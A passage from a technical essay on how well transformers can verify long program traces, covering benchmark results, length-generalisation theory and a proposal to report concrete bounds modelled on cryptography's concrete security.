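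Petty and colleagues found failures at much shorter input lengths. Their benchmark, StateBench, has four levels of difficulty, in which variables keep their first value, take new values, change by a calculation on their own value (such as x = x + 5), or swap values with each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their performance fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

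Lee ran StateBench with an output limit of 16,384 tokens and counted the replies that reached that limit, to separate wrong answers from unfinished ones. Each row covers 30 inputs of 32,000 tokens.

| Model and level | Correct | Reached the limit | Correct among finished replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, calculations | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, swaps | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 |
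| GPT-6 Sol, calculations | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swaps | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 |

On calculations, Opus was right whenever it finished, so it lost points only when it hit the token limit. GPT-6 Sol nearly always finished but was nearly always wrong. Four times as many tokens and a higher reasoning setting raised its scores only to 4 and 1 out of 30.

### Chains on inputs longer than those in training

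A transformer with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, but this result too shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. A model trained on chains of a thousand steps may fail on chains of ten thousand. Theorists study generalisation to longer inputs with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count how often something has occurred so far and compare the counts. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can solve.

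Experiments support using C-RASP to predict which languages trained transformers can handle at longer lengths. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on a range of regular languages. The models reliably handled inputs much longer than those in training when the language had a C-RASP program, but otherwise their accuracy collapsed soon after the training length. The paper also gives a polynomial-time method to decide whether a regular language has such a program.

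The A5 word problem has no C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) proves that if a C-RASP program can write the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem using a fixed vocabulary, the problem is in TC0. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, the guarantee of generalising to longer inputs covers no fixed-vocabulary chain for A5, although a transformer with suitable weights can write one. In the paper's experiments, small transformers trained on chains for parity, formula evaluation and permutations all failed to generalise to longer inputs.

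Developers who control the format of the trace can avoid the theorem's limit. One obstacle is finding the latest value of a variable among many earlier ones. In the eight-line swap program, the last line might read "place 3 now holds 1". A model that later needs the content of place 3 has to find the most recent such entry, which C-RASP programs cannot do in general. Kraus and colleagues instead record each change with both the old and new values, as in "place 3 changes from 3 to 1". If the trace also records the starting value as a change, the model can find the current value by counting, because it is the one with one more change into it than out of it.

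Their method also gives every memory cell a unique label, so the vocabulary has to grow with the problem. They proved that, with both changes, the idealised learner can simulate any Turing machine at all lengths, using a number of tokens proportional to the running time. The new formats improved generalisation in small trained models, and also helped when Kraus and colleagues used them in prompts for existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

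### What success at tested lengths guarantees

A model that is right on every possible input up to some length N might still be wrong on longer ones. Whether a large enough N rules this out depends on how models of the same size can differ. If any two models of that size that compute different functions disagree on some input of at most N tokens, then only one function is consistent with a perfect score up to N.

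Such an N exists for each size because there are only finitely many programs of that size. But in March 2026, *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proved that no algorithm can calculate N for C-RASP programs of depth two or more, or for the equivalent transformers, which store numbers at fixed precision but calculate attention more precisely.

For any equation in whole numbers, the proof constructs a short C-RASP program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve the equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above zero has x = 1,766,319,049. The program also represents x² as a letter count, so the shortest string it accepts has more than 3 × 10^18 letters. On shorter strings, it behaves exactly like a program that always rejects. If an algorithm could calculate N, we could decide whether any given equation has a solution by testing every string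 up to length N. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this.

The theorem rules out a general formula for calculating a safe test length from a model's size, but not a guarantee for one particular task or model.

#### Fixed precision

A formula does exist if attention is also computed at fixed precision. The same paper proved that N then grows at most exponentially with the size of the program, and that some programs need exponentially long strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) found a polynomial bound for strings in compressed form, where a block that repeats a thousand times takes little more space than one copy. This bound better matches the experiments in which transformers generalise quickly, but the number of training examples in the bound is still exponential.

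Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give formulas that apply directly to a model's dimensions. If two fixed-precision transformers agree on all inputs up to the smaller of two lengths, they agree everywhere. For L layers and a vocabulary of V tokens, one of these lengths is the binomial coefficient

C(rL + V, V),

where r depends on the number format. With Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers, its vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and r = 1, this is about 10^250. The other formula depends on the width of the attention heads and gives about 10^627 in bf16. Gemma also has position codes and normalisation, which the theorem leaves out, so the numbers only illustrate the scale.

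Bounds for simpler models are also far too large. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) studies one-layer models at finite precision. Its bound on the required length includes a factor of the vocabulary size to the sixth power. That factor alone is about 3 × 10^32 for Gemma's vocabulary and 5 × 10^10 for the 60 permutations in A5.

The bounds are loose because they must cover every pair of models of the given size, including pairs that differ only in extremely rare circumstances. A trained model may compute something much simpler than its size allows. A proof would have to use that simplicity to get a useful number, but simplicity is hard to measure in a model with billions of weights.

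#### Longer tests and more tests

The work of Henry and colleagues is more useful for deciding whether to use a fixed number of test tokens on longer strings or on more strings. Suppose a fault appears only after 20 particular events, and each random letter has an even chance of causing the next one. A string of 20 letters reveals the fault about once in a million tries, while a string of 40 reveals it 56% of the time. Doubling the length then helps far more than doubling the number of strings. Once most strings are long enough to reveal the fault, extra length adds little and it is better to test more strings.

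A developer can also measure accuracy at the input length the verifier will handle in use. If a model makes no errors on 299 random inputs of that length, its success rate there is above 99%, with 95% confidence. Lee's classifier for reading steps passed this test, but it made one error when the test was repeated on another machine with new inputs, which lowered the bound to 98.4%.

With a different model, the classifier failed on one of 299 inputs of about 197,000 tokens. In one attempt at 262,000 tokens, it failed on 30 of 299, and the errors were concentrated near the end of the input.

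## State the result as a concrete bound

No experiment could refute the sentence "Transformers are in TC0, so they cannot check program traces", because it gives no length, model or error rate. For complete traces it is also false, since shallow circuits can check them. A testable version has this form:

*A verifier with L layers reads a claim and a trace of n steps, writes at most T tokens, accepts at least a share 1 − α of the true claims and rejects at least a share 1 − β of the false ones.*

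To call the check impossible is to claim that no setting of the weights reaches both rates, so a single model that reaches both would disprove it. Enough errors on a test set would disprove the claim that a particular model can do the check.

### A template

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Task | What makes a claim true, and where the inputs come from |
| Trace | What it records, its longest gap and the size of the state |
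| Length | Steps and tokens |
| Model | Layers, vector length, number of weights, and the gates used to measure size and depth |
| Number format | Stored values, attention weights and running sums |
| Resources | Chain-of-thought tokens, number of calls and any tools |
| Error rates | False claims accepted and true claims rejected, on every input or on average |
| Scope | One trained model, some setting of the weights, or every setting |

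Each figure also needs a label for the kind of support it has:

- "Proved" means that a theorem with known constants covers this length and this model.
- "Constructed" means that someone has specified a circuit or a set of weights that does the job.
- "Conjectured" means that the figure relies on something unproved, such as TC0 ≠ NC1, independent errors, or a curve extended beyond its data.
- "Measured" means that someone ran a test, and the label should come with the length, the sample size and a confidence bound.

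Lee's certificates for the classifier that reads steps are a good example of how to report measured entries. Lee specified the model, task and input length in each certificate and fixed the test inputs before the run. Lee counted whole inputs instead of single steps because an early mistake makes the later states wrong. In one input, a misreading at step 278 left the state wrong at all 43,410 later positions. After that failure, Lee drew a new sample of 473 inputs, large enough to show a success rate of 99% with one failure allowed. The classifier passed 472 of them, and Lee reported the two samples separately instead of pooling them.

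### The precedent in cryptography

Cryptographers had the same problem with asymptotic statements. They used to call an encryption scheme provably secure if any polynomial-time attack on it would solve some hard problem in polynomial time. An engineer can't use that definition to choose a key length or decide how much data a key can safely encrypt. Rogaway recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that cryptographers associated provable security with asymptotic analyses and inefficient designs until he and Mihir Bellare developed a more practical approach.

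*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) applies this approach to ciphers in everyday use. It defines security through a game in which an attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. The scheme encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second of every pair, and the attacker has to tell which. The attacker's advantage is 0 if it guesses blindly and 1 if it is always right.

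Their theorems bound the advantage of any attacker with a given running time, number of queries and amount of ciphertext. They count these resources separately because real ciphertexts are usually harder to get than computing time.

One of the schemes is CBC, a standard way to encrypt a long message with a cipher that works on blocks of l bits. After m blocks, the advantage is at most

2ε + (m² − m)/2^l,

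where ε is the best advantage against the block cipher itself with similar resources. With 64-bit blocks, the second term reaches one in a million after 34 megabytes of data. With 128-bit blocks, it takes about 295 petabytes. Bellare and colleagues also describe attacks that match the bound up to a constant factor, so the limit on data is real and not an artefact of the proof.

#### Choosing a key length

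An attacker can also try every key. The US standards agency NIST, in NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, estimates that finding a 128-bit key for the AES cipher this way takes 2^143 logic gates. That is 2^15 gates for each of the 2^128 keys. An attacker who can afford B gates therefore finds a k-bit key with probability of about

B / 2^(k + 15).

According to *Update on category 1 security*, a post on NIST's discussion forum, a search of 2^143 gates is 6 to 10 orders of magnitude more expensive than a nation state could afford. The cautious end of that range, 6 orders of magnitude, gives B = 2^123.

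| Key length | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 108 bits | Certain |
| 118 bits | One in a thousand |
| 128 bits | One in a million |

Someone who accepts a risk of one in a million would choose 128 bits. The choice depends on the stated budget and risk, and on the assumption that no attack is much faster than trying keys.

NIST's estimates for quantum computers also include serial depth, the number of gates run in sequence. If the attacker is limited to depth D, a quantum search for a 128-bit AES key takes 2^170/D gates. The quantum computers that engineers envisage could run about 2^40 gates in sequence in a year, and at that depth the search needs 2^130 gates. At a depth of 2^64, it needs 2^106.

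#### What carries over to verifiers

A bound for transformer verifiers can take the same form as one in cryptography, with named resources, an explicit success probability, and an upper bound given alongside the best known method, but it lacks the same kind of evidence. Cryptographers agree on a hard problem, finding the key, and have published attempts to solve it faster for more than two decades. For serial checking, there is no agreed estimate of the minimum depth needed for, say, 10,000 steps of a general program, and no comparable record of attempts to find shallower circuits at fixed sizes.

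The closest equivalent is probably graph connectivity when each vertex has few edges. Sanford and colleagues discuss a standard model of parallel computing in which machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. All known methods for this problem seem to need a number of rounds proportional to log n. Researchers conjecture that no faster method exists, and they already use this conjecture to derive other lower bounds. But it doesn't specify constants, so it doesn't give a number of rounds for a graph with 1,000 vertices.

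Safety margins are also harder to add to a verifier than to a cryptographic key. Twenty more bits of key multiply the attacker's work by about a million and add very little computation for the user. Doubling a verifier's layers roughly doubles its compute, but for a general program it only doubles the number of steps the known constructions can handle. A fuller trace usually adds margin with the least extra compute.

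### An 80-layer verifier and 10,000 steps

Suppose a program makes 10,000 separately chosen swaps in a list of five numbers, and the claim to be checked is the final list. Each line of the program takes 8 tokens and each recorded list takes 12. The verifier has 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers, 70 billion weights and a context window of a million tokens. It stores values in bf16 and keeps running sums in 32 bits.

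The swaps are random. The verifier should accept at least 90% of correct inputs and reject at least 90% of inputs with one false entry. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives the model a depth of about 7,100 levels at its full window, and reading the complete trace takes about 10^20 two-input gates.

| | Full trace | A list after every 100 lines | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 200,000 | 81,200 | 80,000 |
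| Tokens written before the verdict | None | None | 160,000 to 280,000 (conjectured) |
| Depth of a circuit for the check (constructed) | 4 | 25 | 45 |
| Layers to cover the longest gap in one pass (constructed) | 5 | 33 | 61 |
| Errors allowed on correct inputs (conjectured) | One in 95,000 steps | One in 950 stretches | One in 95,000 steps |
| Weakest entry | How often it misses a false line | Error rate per stretch | Success rate at 10,000 steps |

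The circuits in the table have at most about 1.4 × 10^8 AND gates, far fewer than the pass has. So no theorem about circuit size or depth can rule out doing any of the three checks in one pass, even without a chain of thought.

The row for layers uses Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages. It leaves out the layers needed to combine the 8 tokens of each line and to join the results. Even with no trace, 19 layers remain for these steps. The construction also relies on a position code that bf16 can't represent at these lengths, so it doesn't fit the number format in the statement. The allowed error rates are conjectured because they assume independent errors.

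#### Full trace

We understand well how a verifier can check a full trace, but not how often it would miss an error. The closest measurement is the near-perfect accuracy of Lee's classifier, but it shows whether a model can read each step, not whether it would notice that one list doesn't follow from the previous one. A direct test would put one false line at a random place in each trace. If the verifier caught all of 29 such lines, its detection rate would be above 90%, with 95% confidence. The verifier would also need a separate test on correct traces.

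#### Gaps of 100 steps

For gaps of 100 steps, Merrill and Sabharwal's fit suggests that a purpose-trained model needs about 16 layers to reach 95% accuracy, which is within the range of depths they tested. But if the verifier had an independent 5% chance of error on each stretch, a correct trace with 100 stretches would pass only 0.6% of the time. An 80-layer model might be much more accurate than a 16-layer one, but the fit doesn't show by how much.

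#### No trace

If the verifier isn't given a trace, it has to write one. The token count in the table assumes 16 to 28 tokens per swap, which Lee measured on documents with 1,000 swaps. Getting five documents out of five correct only supports a success rate of at least 55%. At 55%, the verifier would get ten stretches of 1,000 swaps in a row right 0.25% of the time.

The measurement may not apply to an 80-layer model, since Lee tested commercial models whose designs are largely secret. The open model Qwen3.8-27B did much worse on a related task, tracking every step correctly in 6 of 8 lists of 128 permutations and in 1 of 4 lists of 256.

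This entry could be improved for roughly $100. If all 29 of 29 runs were correct, each with 10,000 swaps, they would show a success rate above 90%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $0.33 per document of 1,000 swaps, and the $100 estimate assumes that the cost grows in proportion to length.

The stated bound changes again when the models can use a tool. Lee also had seven models list the swaps, 50 lines at a time, while a small program applied them in order. With this setup, all seven solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps, and the cost for Sonnet fell by 55%.

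#### A program with a large memory

These results depend on the state being small. For a general program, the fastest known construction takes three layers per instruction, so it would need 300 layers for a gap of 100 steps and 30,000 for a missing trace. Both exceed 80 layers, though a better construction might fit. The full-trace column would change little if the trace recorded every value that each step reads.

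### Objections to concrete figures

Depth figures depend on the gates and on how carefully someone optimises the circuit, as the three figures for Gemma 3 1B showed. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way. In cryptography, *GAUGE* (2026) treats a security estimate as a function over a family of cost models instead of choosing a single model.

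An estimate for a verifier can do the same, and if the conclusion holds for every reasonable set of gates, the choice of gates doesn't matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a limit on circuit size may not exclude every unrealistic shortcut. For practical decisions, they suggest counting only circuits that experts judge natural.

Concrete figures also go out of date. Lee's room-swap tests ran from 12 to 18 November 2026 on the model versions available that week, and a new version could change the results. A new architecture can also change the depth, as Engels and colleagues found with DiffusionGemma.

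The depth of ordinary transformers grows slowly, and the entries for the task and the trace don't depend on the model. A statement that carries a date needs new model entries with each release. Recalculating the depth formula takes minutes, and repeating the measurements takes longer.

False precision is a more serious risk. NIST avoids exact "bits of security" for new encryption schemes and sorts them into five broad categories, each defined by a familiar task such as finding a 128-bit AES key. Whether a scheme meets its category can still be disputed. For the scheme Kyber-512, a forum post titled *Re: Kyber security level?* cites estimates of 2^151 and 2^154 bit operations, about 250 to 2,000 times NIST's minimum of 2^143, but describes the analyses as inadequately tested and possibly wrong in either direction.

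Estimates for verifiers have had far less scrutiny than that. Those that depend on extrapolation should be rounded to a power of ten, and nobody should rely on a factor-of-two margin. Categories might work here too, so that a check could count as, for example, "at least as serial as an A5 word problem of length 1,000".

### When the class statement is better

A concrete bound for one model doesn't cover other models, and nothing fully makes up for this loss of generality. For questions about every model of some type, the class statement is better to quote.

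The theorems of He and colleagues, for example, hold however a model was trained. The researchers apply them to Jev, a commercial model released in 2026 that answers in a single pass and is meant for tasks such as classification and routing. If a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1 holds, no training method can make such a model better than guessing on sufficiently long random A5 problems. Testing one version of Jev couldn't establish this for every training method.

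Class results also help compare designs before anyone builds them. For example, they show that adding any fixed number of hidden reasoning steps leaves a model in the same class.

A class statement is also easier to check and reuse. *The Foundational Cryptography Framework* (2014), which presents computer-checked security proofs, first derives a concrete bound and then an asymptotic one. With the asymptotic result, readers don't have to inspect the attacker used in the proof or the formula for its advantage.

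Anyone who quotes a class statement should keep its conditions: the conjecture, the fixed number of layers, the assumed precision and the words "at every length". Lee does this well, choosing permutations of five objects because of the class result but pointing out that the result does not establish why a model makes errors on inputs of finite length.
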